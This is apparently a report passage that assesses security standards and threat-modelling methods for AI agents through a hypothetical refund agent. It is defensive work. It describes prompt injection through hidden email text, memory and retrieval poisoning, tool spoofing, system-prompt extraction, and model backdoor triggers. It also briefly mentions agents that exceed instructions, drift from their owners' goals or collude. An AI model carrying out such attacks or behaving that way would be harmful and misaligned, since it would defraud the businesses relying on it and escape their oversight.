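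The taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is further along. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens. Hamin wrote it with four co-authors from NIST, the UK's AI Security Institute, a university and a company. This edition concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). It draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and NIST's own research, so it rests more on published experiments than the Profile does. However, like a risk list, it sets no requirements for products.

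### One entry in the Cyber AI Profile

Entry PR.AA-01 covers identities and credentials (passwords, keys and anything else that proves who or what is asking for access). In May, NIST used this entry to show how new text about agents might look.

| Part of the entry | What PR.AA-01 contains | What it could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The organisation manages identities and credentials for authorised users, services and hardware | The shop knows which accounts exist and who controls each one |
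| General consideration | Give AI systems unique, traceable identities | The agent has its own account at the payment service |
| Proposed priority | 1 for securing AI, 2 for using AI in defence, 1 for resisting AI-enabled attacks | Deal with this early |
| Consideration for securing AI | Organisations need to trace actions to the AI system that took them | The payment log shows which refunds the agent paid |
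| Possible addition for agents | Store secrets in approved vaults, not in code, prompts or settings files | No email can trick the agent into revealing a payment key that was never in its prompt |
| References | Controls in SP 800-53, and material from OWASP and others | Places to look for more detailed requirements |

The outcome alone rates level 1 for testability because an assessor can only form an opinion about whether a company "manages" its credentials. The considerations raise it to level 2, since a technician can check whether the agent has its own account. But the entry doesn't specify how quickly the shop must cancel a stolen key or how many of the agent's actions the log must capture.

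Commenters thought the draft needed more about agents generally. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May session describes three ways to add this material: in a separate section, under every outcome, or only where agents make a real difference. NIST prefers the third because it wants to keep the Profile balanced between different kinds of AI. A separate section would probably have been easier for buyers to attach to a contract, but NIST worried that organisations would find it harder to apply alongside the rest of the Profile.

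The essay also lists safeguards that NIST might add. Several would suit the shop well, including transaction limits, extra approval for sensitive actions, access that expires, treating all outside content as untrusted, and a way to shut the agent down. The essay is a discussion paper, so nobody can comply with it, but a buyer can already turn its list into questions for a vendor.

### From a control to an assessment

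SP 800-53 is already final, and so is its companion, SP 800-53A, which sets out a procedure for assessing each control. NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software and says the overlays can use the existing procedures. Buyers can therefore see now how an assessment of an agent might work.

Control AC-6, "least privilege", requires an organisation to give users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. SP 800-53A gives the assessor three methods for determining whether the organisation does this: examine, interview and test. It suggests what to assess with each method, and the assessor chooses among the suggestions.

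| Method | What SP 800-53A suggests | What an assessor could do for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Policies, lists of access rights, system settings and logs | Compare the agent's permissions with its tasks, and look for any it has never used |
| Interview | Administrators, security staff and the people who decide what access each task needs | Ask who approved the agent's access to the order database, and why it covers every customer |
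| Test | The mechanisms that enforce least privilege | Use the agent's own credentials to request a $201 refund, change a customer's address and delete a log entry |

The system should refuse all three requests in the last row. If it refuses only two, the assessor records the control as "other than satisfied" and describes the problem. That finding is far more informative than a claim of being "aligned with NIST", but a buyer should also ask which methods the assessor used. An outside assessor who only examines documents and interviews staff provides level 1 validation. If the assessor also runs the tests, the validation is at least level 2.

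The procedure is at level 2 for testability, because the assessor must still choose the tests and decide how thorough to be. Some related requirements also contain blanks. One enhancement to AC-6 requires regular privilege reviews but lets each organisation decide how often, which leaves the same loophole as OWASP's requirement on replacing credentials. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls, so a good overlay for agents might fill in such blanks.

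It could also settle the harder question of whom the agent acts for. If the refund agent acts for the shop, it needs permission to pay refunds, but if it acts for the customer whose email it is reading, it should not have that permission. David C passes on the second, stricter rule. The wording of AC-6 allows both readings, which lead to very different products.

However it is worded, a least-privilege requirement also can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. Under the shop's reading, paying refunds is part of the agent's job. The assessor's tests would catch excess access but not misuse of the access the job requires, so the shop would still have to send the agent the 200 test emails.

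### What companies asked NIST to do

NIST's standards centre also issued a formal public request for information on how to secure agents. NIST counted more than 500 responses and plans to use them in the overlay for agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary by Wallsten and Lam (2026) for the think tank Technology Policy Institute, reports just over 80 substantive comments, filed in March 2026. It links to filings from about 70 organisations, most of them companies or trade associations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and JPMorgan Chase. Several universities and think tanks also responded, as did California's privacy regulator.

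Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of writing a new one. They widely regarded prompt injection through outside material as the greatest threat. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued that at least one safeguard must sit outside the model and follow fixed rules, like the $200 limit in the payment service's code. Many also asked for least privilege, isolation of the agent from other systems, monitoring, and human approval that becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without anyone checking.

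Companies with competing products agreed on much of this, which is mildly reassuring, but their agreement doesn't show that the safeguards work. Some of the companies also sell what they recommended. Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domain names. Either proposal may be good, but NIST can't judge that by how many companies support it.

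The disagreements were mostly about details:

- Trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that leaves companies free to choose their methods, while other respondents asked for standard evaluations and a layer of enforcement outside the model, which would leave less freedom.
- Supporters of agent identities offered several different designs.
- Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, wanted each agent to run in its own virtual machine. Many companies use containers, which are lighter, but containers on one computer share the core of its operating system.
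- ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small ones.

Wallsten and Lam take the last point seriously. They don't think any one company can dictate the rules, because the respondents work on so many parts of the technology. They worry more that the identity design NIST chooses will become the default and give its inventor a lasting advantage. They also expect "voluntary" standards to become hard to refuse once courts, insurers and government purchasers start using them. If they are right, a vendor may one day follow a NIST document because its insurer requires it, and its compliance would be weak evidence that the document's advice works.

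A few respondents asked for better evidence. Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents, and Lockheed Martin wanted a shared database of AI vulnerabilities. Researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure should be reliable between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. If the refund agent handled 1,000 requests a day, it would make one mistake a day at the lower figure and one every hundred days at the higher. These figures describe reliability in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds the one request in 100,000 that fails can send it repeatedly.

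Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out a gap in how the US government defines security incidents. The existing definitions fit badly if the refund agent uses its own valid login to pay the wrong people, because nobody has broken in. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) now defines a "control incident" for agents that exceed their instructions. The definition leaves out actions that an attacker instructed, and the document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents.

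### The joint guidance from six agencies

Unlike NIST's drafts, the six agencies' guidance on adopting agents is final. The Canadian edition is *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The other five agencies are the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK, and the US National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST is not an author, so a vendor shouldn't describe this as NIST guidance.

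The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They want organisations to manage these risks within their existing security arrangements, work out in advance what could go wrong, and keep checking the agent after they deploy it. They also suggest considering whether a company needs an agent at all. It may be safer to simplify a repetitive task or stop doing it. The shop, for instance, might find that most refund emails come from one badly worded returns page.

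Vendors are unlikely to quote that advice, or the agencies' restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent moves money and reads customers' personal details, so on a strict reading the agencies would advise the shop not to use it. A vendor could argue, perhaps reasonably, that a $200 limit and a clerk's approval make the task low-risk, but the order database would still contain sensitive information. A vendor that claims its refund agent is "aligned with Five Eyes guidance" (the Five Eyes are these five countries' intelligence alliance) should have to explain how it dealt with that restriction.

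The agencies treat the security of agents as unsettled. One of their headings is "Evolving security as technology matures", and their caution about sensitive work suggests they don't yet trust the available safeguards. NIST was also frank about this in May, when its discussion paper asked participants what significant gaps current practices leave for agents. The agencies probably see attacks that most companies never hear about, so their caution deserves some weight, but it is still expert judgement. It doesn't help a buyer choose between two agents that both have access to payments.

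### What a claim to follow NIST is worth

Nobody can be "NIST certified" under any of these documents, because none contains what a certification scheme needs. The Profile lists voluntary outcomes, the taxonomy defines terms, and the agent overlays don't exist yet. Megas and colleagues add that naming a product in the Profile does not imply that NIST recommends or endorses it. A company that wants a certificate for how it manages AI needs a different standard, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

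An outside assessor can still check a system against SP 800-53 using the procedures in SP 800-53A. The assessor's report covers one system at one time. It can be excellent evidence, but it isn't a certificate from NIST, and its value depends on the quality of the assessor and the tests.

A vendor's claim to follow a draft is useful if it is specific. "We compared version 4.2 of our agent with the preliminary draft of December 2025, and here are the outcomes we don't meet" shows that the vendor has done real work, and the buyer can check it. The vendor should also say what it will do when the draft changes. NIST plans to add material on agents and may remove the priorities, so a comparison from early 2026 may not apply to the next version.

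### Slow but open

NIST published its concept paper for the Profile in February 2025. It was still reviewing comments 21 months later, and at least one more public draft was still to come. OWASP produced its list for agents in little more than a year. NIST's delay hurts buyers because vendors will offer their own frameworks in the meantime.

Slow drafting may also make the final text vaguer. One of NIST's reasons for dropping priorities is that they could make the Profile outdated, which is a sensible concern for a document that takes years to write. But precise numbers and rankings go out of date fastest, and buyers need them most to test a product.

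The openness has benefits, however. Before NIST made the Profile final, public comments showed how little it covered agents. Buyers can read which options NIST considered, which one it prefers and why. Few vendors offer anything similar for their own frameworks. Comments on the Profile are also subject to release under the US Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can find out what each company asked for. As at OWASP, though, companies with products to sell have the most reason to take part.

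The shop can write its contract before NIST finishes the overlay. The current revision of SP 800-53, from September 2020, already has a least-privilege control, AC-6, that covers software acting on someone's behalf. The contract can require AC-6, list the three requests that the payment service and database must refuse, and require the vendor to reassess the agent when NIST publishes the overlay.

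## Case studies: threat-modelling methods for agents

OWASP's list and NIST's drafts are general, so they don't describe how someone would attack the shop's own refund agent. Threat modelling means working that out. Several methods now exist for AI agents, and the evidence for them comes largely from case studies, in which researchers apply a method to one or two systems and describe what they found.

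A case study can show that a method is usable, but measuring how many threats it misses requires a separate list of the actual threats. The studies of MAESTRO and ATAG, two methods for agents, had no such list. Researchers made one for STRIDE, an older method for ordinary software, and found that students using STRIDE overlooked about two-thirds of the threats.

### From a diagram to a list of threats

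In *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) describe threat modelling as four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. For the refund agent, the shop would first draw a diagram showing how the model reads incoming emails alongside the order records and how the agent sends instructions to the payment service. The shop would then list ways to attack each part and decide whether to fix each problem, limit the damage or accept the risk. The fourth question is the hardest, because a team can't know how many threats it missed.

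Threat-modelling methods differ mainly in how they help a team work out what can go wrong. Microsoft's STRIDE sorts threats into six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), Huang (2025) argues that STRIDE and five other established methods don't adequately cover dangers such as poisoned training data, agents whose goals drift from their owner's, and agents that collude. He proposes MAESTRO to fill these gaps.

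| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | A description of the agent, split into seven layers | Threats within and across the layers, ranked by risk, with planned responses |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack that someone has seen or imagined | Standard names for the attacker's tactic (the aim) and technique (the means) |
| ATFAA with SHIELD | A description of how the agent reasons and what it interacts with | Threats sorted by where they arise, and defences against them |
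| ATAG | A map of the agents and tools, known weaknesses in their models, and rules for combining the two | A graph of the routes an attacker could take, with a risk score for each |

ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of attacks, so a team still needs a procedure for deciding which entries apply. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, used it to label attacks in their own database. One label, "Exfiltration via RAG Poisoning", means stealing data by planting text in the documents that a model searches. They point out that ATLAS doesn't specify which versions of a model an attack works on, or the steps for carrying it out. A vendor that has "mapped" its framework to ATLAS has therefore shown that it uses the same names for attacks, but not that the framework can stop them.

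ATFAA, by Narajala and Narayan, is a set of threat categories for agents, and SHIELD is its companion set of defences. Gandhi and colleagues note that people have to apply ATFAA by hand.

### MAESTRO and the refund agent

Huang's procedure has six steps, which the shop could combine into four. It would first sort the parts of the refund agent into the seven layers. Next, it would pick out which of the roughly 50 threats that Huang lists apply to the agent. The table gives one of these threats for each layer.

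| Layer | Part of the refund agent | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Someone hid a trigger in the model that makes it misbehave |
| 2. Data operations | Order records, the returns policy and the agent's memory | An attacker alters an order record |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that connects the model to its tools, including the order-lookup add-on | An attacker takes over the add-on |
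| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An attacker floods them with traffic |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and dashboards | The logs expose customers' addresses |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and an AI fraud filter | A fraudster learns to get past the filter |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, clerks and other systems that deal with the agent | A customer manipulates the agent into misusing its refund tool |

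The third step is to look for threats that cross layers. Suppose an attacker takes over the order-lookup add-on (layer 3) and makes it falsely report that a customer has returned a coat. The agent saves this in its memory (layer 2). The model reads the record and concludes that the customer deserves a refund (layer 1). The dashboard shows an ordinary payment of $150 (layer 5). An analyst who studied only the model would find nothing wrong with its decision, and the $200 limit wouldn't block the payment. The shop could stop the attack by having the payment service check with the warehouse's own system that the coat came back.

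Finally, the shop would rate each threat for likelihood and impact and plan its responses. It might add the warehouse check but accept the risk of a hidden trigger in the model, because it has no way to inspect the model. The exercise is useful because it produces a specific requirement ("no refund without a return in the warehouse system") that a technician can test. But MAESTRO itself is only at level 1 for testability, because Huang gives no pass mark, so an assessor can only read the finished threat model and form an opinion of it.

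### Case studies of MAESTRO

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. They listed ten threats, scored them and tested two. They first replayed a recorded flood of traffic at 10,000 packets a second, which increased the time between the agent's dashboard updates from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13. In the second test, they added 20 false reports of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent then recorded traffic for much longer than necessary, which slowed its detection of real problems.

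The researchers concluded that the results support MAESTRO, but the tests mainly show that two of the ten threats are real. The study had no control group, such as a second team analysing the same agent without MAESTRO, and no independent list of true threats. A competent engineer would probably have thought of flooding the agent with traffic anyway. The researchers recommended defences for every layer but tested only the attacks.

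The study shows how much a threat's score depends on the analyst's judgement. Zambare and colleagues multiplied three ratings from 1 to 3, for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation. They rated poisoning of the agent's stored knowledge 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, the joint lowest score of the ten threats. After the test with the false reports, however, they described that attack as "low-effort". Raising the ease rating to 3 would give 27, the joint highest score, so a company that fixes problems in order of score would move this one from among the last to among the first. The original rating may still be defensible, because the researchers edited the file by hand and a real attacker would first need access to it.

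Assigning threats to layers is also a matter of judgement. Zambare and colleagues do this in two tables, which give different main layers for poisoned memory, compromised suppliers and attacks through other agents. Prompt injection is even harder to place. Huang doesn't name it in his lists for the seven layers, though he discusses it elsewhere in the article. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) assigns a similar threat to layer 1 because the threat exploits how the model responds to text.

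That seems reasonable, but it could lead a team to look for the fix in the model too. David C instead recommends safeguards outside the model, such as the $200 limit in the payment service's code.

In a larger and more careful study, Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to analyse AP2, a Google protocol for agents that shop and pay on a person's behalf, and listed 48 threats. No complete public test system existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight threats they scored as high-risk.

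To test whether other people would score the threats the same way, eight outside raters assessed threats from a sample of 25, using the inputs to AIVSS, OWASP's severity score. Their answers led to the same severity band as the original in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). This is encouraging, but the raters had detailed instructions, two practice examples and a finished list of threats. The result shows that trained people can agree on how serious a threat is once someone has found it, but not that they would find the same threats.

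Agreement between raters also doesn't settle which formula to use. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages the ordinary severity score and the total for the ten agent factors. For one threat, in which an attacker poisons what the agent reads before it pays, the two figures were 8.3 and 6.5:

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2, or "high"

The same figures in the version 0.8 formula give a different result:

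8.3 + (10 − 8.3) × (6.5 / 10) × 0.97 ≈ 9.4, or "critical"

A buyer who compares severity scores from two vendors should therefore check that both used the same version.

The researchers also compared their list with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. They ran it once for each of five ways of deploying AP2. It found 32 of the 48 threats, 13 of them only in part. Two outside specialists reviewed the other 16 and, after settling one disagreement, judged all of them valid and distinct.

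The comparison favoured MAESTRO in two ways. Researchers who had studied the protocol closely applied MAESTRO, while the other results came from five runs of a program, so MAESTRO's better result could reflect the effort rather than the method. The researchers also used their own MAESTRO list as the standard, so MAESTRO was bound to come out ahead. An independent list might have contained threats that both methods missed.

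STRIDE-GPT produced 124 threat descriptions, and every one matched a threat already on the researchers' list. If the researchers had missed most of the real threats, a different method would probably have found at least one of them. The list may therefore be fairly complete, but both analyses started from the same description of the protocol, so both could have missed threats that the description didn't reveal.

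MAESTRO is at level 1 on the scale for independent validation. Outsiders have used it in one study and reviewed a list it helped produce in another, but neither study measured whether using it makes agents harder to attack.

### ATAG and the problem of testing your own rules

Attackers often combine several small weaknesses, and ATAG finds these combinations automatically. It extends MulVAL, a program that does the same for computer networks. The analyst describes which agents exist, how they communicate and which models they use. ATAG then applies a set of rules to this description. For example, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes input from users, its model has a known weakness and nothing filters the input. Other rules trace how the attack could spread to the next agent.

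Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on a trip planner with three agents and an email assistant with five. In the trip planner, an attacker inserts an instruction to rely on a malicious travel blog. The second agent reads the blog, and the third sends the traveller to a dangerous place. In the email assistant, the attacker tricks the system into revealing its instructions, then uses them to steal information from the inbox.

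ATAG's graphs showed both attacks, which the researchers took as validation. But they had devised the attacks themselves and written rules to describe them, so the graphs were almost certain to include them. The study had no control group and no independent list of threats. A stronger test would have been to let someone else attack the two applications and count how many successful attacks were already in the graphs. For now, ATAG is at level 0 for independent validation.

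Two design choices could also mislead a buyer. ATAG takes its list of weaknesses from a database that had 44 records when the study appeared. If the refund agent's model isn't in the database, the agent's graph may show no weaknesses only because nobody has added a record. ATAG also estimates the harm from a compromised agent by counting its connections to other agents. It could therefore underestimate the harm if the refund agent's only connection is to an agent that makes payments, which is the access an attacker wants.

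Because ATAG is a program, it applies its rules the same way every time. A vendor could rerun it after each change to its product, whereas few teams would repeat the analysis by hand that often.

### How many threats STRIDE users missed

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published the first measurements of STRIDE in 2015, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. They observed 57 master's students working in teams to analyse a newspaper publisher's online system. Two of the researchers listed the threats in STRIDE's reference catalogue that applied to the system, and marked the teams' reports against that list.

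In the first two years of the study, the teams found an average of 36% of the threats, and 19% of the threats they reported were wrong. In the third year, other teams analysed a version that already had some security controls. They found 31%, and 24% of the threats they reported were wrong. During the first two years, the weakest team correctly identified 8 threats and the strongest 53, although they had the same training and used the same method. Teams that spent longer on the work didn't find more.

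The students had the catalogue in front of them, so they could have looked up every threat they missed. It seemed to the researchers that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. This weakens the case for newer methods whose main contribution is a longer list. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, and they rated the method as fairly easy.

The study had no control group, so it doesn't show whether the students would have done worse without STRIDE. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after the analysis, and the later requirements were much more thorough. For example, every team had neglected how the system would verify users' identities before the analysis. But by the second attempt they had also spent longer with the system.

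Later researchers ran controlled experiments that compared two variants of STRIDE, one that examines each part of a system separately and one that examines the interactions between parts. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) reports the original experiment. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated it with different students in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*.

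| Study | Participants | Share of true threats found | Share of reported threats that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | 57 students | 36% and 31% | 19% and 24% |
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* | 110 students | Significantly different for the two variants | 38% and 42% |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students | Not measured | 60% and 57% |

The error rates in the last column are hard to compare. Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if the students hadn't described it properly, and one pair submitted 70 threats, 63 of which counted as wrong. Their students also worked in pairs, whereas the original teams had about four or five members and twice as much time. Neither experiment found a significant difference in accuracy between the two variants.

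Professionals may do better than students. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) had two teams of industry specialists analyse the same system for updating vehicle software. One team used STRIDE and ranked the threats afterwards. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant that begins with the most valuable assets, and found twice as many high-priority threats. Each method had only one team, so the difference could easily have come from the people. The journal version, which has the same title, covers two industrial cases and reports the same advantage for eSTRIDE, which makes the result a little more convincing. Both methods found the same total number of threats.

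None of these percentages applies directly to MAESTRO or ATAG, because the participants were mostly students and the systems were not AI agents. Methods made for agents might do better because they include threats that STRIDE leaves out, or worse because they give people more to consider. Until someone measures this, buyers should assume that a threat model for an agent is incomplete, whichever method the vendor used. If a vendor's team listed 20 true threats and did as well as the students in 2015, it would have missed about 35 to 45 others.

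### What a buyer should ask to see

A buyer learns little from a vendor's statement that it uses MAESTRO, because teams using the same method can produce very different results. The finished threat model is more useful, provided it describes the product on sale and not a typical agent. Aviv and colleagues found that the threats to AP2 depend on how a company sets it up. For example, an attacker who takes over a tool server can influence both sides of a sale if the shopper's and merchant's agents share that server, but only one side if they use separate servers. The diagram in the vendor's threat model should therefore show the tools, memory, accounts and connections that the shop's own agent will have.

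The threat model also needs a date and a product version. If the vendor last updated it in March and gave the agent a tool in June for changing delivery addresses, the threat model won't cover how an attacker might combine address changes with refunds.

The most revealing part of a threat model is often the list of threats that the vendor has accepted without a fix. A threat model with no accepted threats is as suspect as a test record with no failures. The list should include who accepted each threat and why. For the refund agent, one entry might be that a persuasive customer can still get an undeserved refund of up to $200, which the vendor considers tolerable because the shop can cap the daily total. The shop may disagree, but it will know about the risk.

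Buyers should also ask what the vendor assumed. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) reports that threat modellers often leave their assumptions unstated. For instance, the vendor may have assumed that only employees can change the order records. If the shop lets its courier company update them, that assumption is false, and the vendor's conclusions about false returns may be wrong.

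A threat listed in the document may still be present in the product. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner for the threats on their list. With all its checks on, it detected 14 of the 18 threats they tested it on. For the most serious threats, the buyer should ask which test showed that the fix works.

The shop can also estimate how many threats the vendor has missed. Before reading the vendor's threat model, someone at the shop makes their own list of threats. If the vendor lists *n* valid threats, the shop lists *m*, and *k* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *n* × *m* / *k*. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If the vendor lists 20 threats, the shop lists 12 and they share 8, the estimate is 20 × 12 / 8 = 30. The two lists together contain 24 different threats, so about six are probably missing from both. The true number is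 likely to be higher, because both sides will have thought of the obvious threats.

Some vendors will refuse to hand over a threat model because it would also help an attacker. The concern is fair, but they could show the buyer the threat model on a screen or under a confidentiality agreement. If a vendor refuses even this, the buyer has to trust its work based only on the name of the method.

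## Vendor frameworks and published comparisons

While NIST drafts its overlays, Cisco, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have published their own frameworks. All three companies sell products for building or protecting AI agents, so they have an interest in how buyers think about the risks. The frameworks are free to use, and some of their engineering advice is more specific than the public guidance. But none comes with outside evidence that following it makes attacks rarer. The published comparisons of frameworks don't provide that evidence either, because they mostly compare what the documents mention.

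### What the three frameworks contain

Cisco's framework is mainly a catalogue of attacks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into 19 objectives (what the attacker wants), 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. For example, the email that asks the shop's refund agent for money in white text on a white background falls under the objective "Goal Hijacking", the technique "Indirect Prompt Injection" and the subtechnique "Obfuscation". A tester could work through the catalogue and write a few emails for each relevant entry.

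The framework also covers 25 kinds of harmful content, 22 supply chain threats and 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. In one example, an attacker registers a malicious tool with the same name as a real database tool but a higher priority, so agents connect to the malicious one, which could also happen with the shop's order lookup.

Some of Cisco's codes have more than one meaning. AITech-1.3 means "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the body of the report but "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. OB-002 means data theft in one place and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) in another. A contract that requires tests against one of these codes should therefore describe the attack and give the date of the catalogue.

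Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) dates from 2023. According to Google's *Why SAIF?*, it is a public version of the framework the company uses internally. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced version 2.0, which adds guidance on agents. The new part, *Focus on Agents*, follows information through an agent from input to response. It names two main risks, "rogue actions" and the disclosure of sensitive data, and three controls: user approval, limited permissions and logs.

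*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) recommends two layers of defence. The first is a "policy engine", which is ordinary software outside the model that checks each action against fixed rules before it happens. For example, it might block any purchase above $500 and ask the user to confirm any between $100 and $500. The second layer uses AI. Developers train the model to ignore planted instructions, add smaller models that screen its inputs and outputs, and may have a model predict whether the agent's plan will cause harm.

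AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four "scopes" by how much freedom they have, and suggests safeguards for each. It distinguishes agency (what an agent is able and permitted to do) from autonomy (how far it acts without a person).

| Scope | What the agent can do | A refund agent of this kind | One safeguard AWS suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read, but change nothing | Looks up the order and tells a clerk whether a refund is due | Fixed time limits for each step |
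| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes that a person has approved | Prepares a refund for a clerk to approve | Approvals that expire automatically |
| 3. Supervised agency | Act alone once a person has started the task | Works through a batch of emails from a clerk and pays refunds up to $200 | An automatic kill switch |
| 4. Full agency | Start tasks by itself | Watches the inbox and pays refunds as emails arrive | A human override that nobody can tamper with |

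The shop's agent seems to belong in scope 4, because it reacts to whatever arrives. AWS's example of scope 4 is a calendar agent that finds an action item in meeting notes and books the follow-up. But a vendor could argue that the customer's email counts as a person starting the task, which would put the agent in scope 3. Scope 3 comes with lighter safeguards, so a buyer should ask which scope the vendor chose and why.

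### The case for learning from vendors

Vendors' knowledge of real attacks is useful here, as it was for OWASP's list. Kotsovinos and Flynn report that by October 2025 Google had paid outside researchers more than $430,000 for finding AI-related problems in its products. Cisco's catalogue includes examples that its researchers saw in real attacks or produced by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find how it fails. AWS developed its matrix while working with customers who were deploying agents.

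Vendor frameworks also come out quickly. Google published its paper on agents in May 2025, seven months before OWASP released its list. Cisco's report came out in the same month as the OWASP list and already included a critique of it.

The best argument for these documents is their engineering detail, and Díaz and colleagues are unusually frank about what each defence can't do. They explain that it is hard to separate helpful actions from harmful ones with a fixed rule. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be summarising it for a colleague or leaking it to a thief. Similarly, the shop's spending rule treats a $150 refund the same way whether or not the customer sent the coat back. AI-based defences handle context better, but new attacks can get past them, so Díaz and colleagues advise against relying on them alone for critical or irreversible actions.

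AWS similarly recommends a "security box" of fixed controls outside the agent, which an attacker can't get around by manipulating the model. David C and several of the companies that wrote to NIST recommend the same kind of safeguard.

However, outsiders can't inspect most of the experience behind the advice, and the public examples are rather thin. On its agent page, Google illustrates data disclosure with two studies of models' training data, neither of which is about agents. Its one real example of a rogue action is an attack on plugins for ChatGPT, a competitor's product. Google may well have many better examples that it hasn't published.

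### Following the advice without buying the product

Buyers can use Cisco's catalogue of threats without buying its products, and Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* describes it as "vendor-agnostic". The company also offers free open-source tools that scan for some of the threats. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the first release doesn't fully map the attacks to controls, and Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) reported that Cisco was still building its catalogue of mitigations. Cisco has also built the framework into AI Defense, a paid product that includes ways to detect and mitigate the threats, so buyers may find more safeguards there than in the free material.

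Google's and AWS's main recommendations don't depend on their products either. The shop could write Google's spending rule into any payment service that allows custom limits, and AWS's lists of safeguards don't name any AWS products. But some of the safeguards for scope 4 would be hard to build. Few online shops could develop their own machine-learning system to detect unusual behaviour, so most would have to buy one.

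| Framework | Testability | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's framework | 0: it describes attacks and sets no requirements that a product could meet | 2: it has a date and acknowledges that the controls are incomplete |
| Google's SAIF 2.0 | 2: a technician could test most of the safeguards, but the buyer has to set the pass marks | 2: it has a version number, and the accompanying paper explains the weaknesses of each type of defence |
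| AWS's matrix | 2 for approvals that expire, but 1 for "self-healing security" | 1: it gives general warnings, such as to be selective about scope 4 |

All three are at level 0 for independent validation, because nobody without a stake in the result has shown that agents built in these ways are harder to attack.

Google's documents also differ on which of an agent's actions a person must approve. *Focus on Agents* calls for approval of any action that changes a user's data or that the agent takes on the user's behalf. Díaz and colleagues require it only for critical or irreversible actions, and their sample rule allows purchases below $100 without approval. A vendor that says it "follows SAIF" could be using either standard, so a clerk might have to approve every refund, or the agent might pay most of them alone.

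Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is even easier to satisfy. It has seven yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether the company has tested how its agent handles prompt injection. A company whose agent failed every test could truthfully answer yes. If it answers no, the report repeats the question instead of giving advice. Google fairly describes the assessment as a way to start conversations, and a vendor shouldn't offer the completed form as evidence of security.

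Another problem is that AWS's list for scope 4 includes "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation", which are hard to reconcile with the company's advice to put fixed controls outside the agent. If software can raise the refund limit when it detects changed conditions, an attacker can try to manipulate it into doing so. The shop should ask for a maximum that only a person can change.

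### Validation by mapping

Some developers try to validate their security framework by mapping it to a better-known one. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) propose MAAIS, which arranges 35 controls in seven layers, from secure hardware to monitoring. To validate it, they listed which layers address each of 12 attacker tactics from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. For "Exfiltration" (getting stolen data out of a system), they chose the data and infrastructure layers. They concluded that the mapping helps confirm that MAAIS effectively addresses the tactics.

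MAAIS's designers call this exercise preliminary, and it involved no agent and no attacks. It was also very unlikely to fail, because the layers are so broad that at least one is bound to relate to any tactic, and the designers themselves decided what counted as a match. The exercise maps tactics to whole layers, so a reader can't tell which of the seven infrastructure controls is supposed to stop data from leaving. MAAIS is at level 0 for independent validation.

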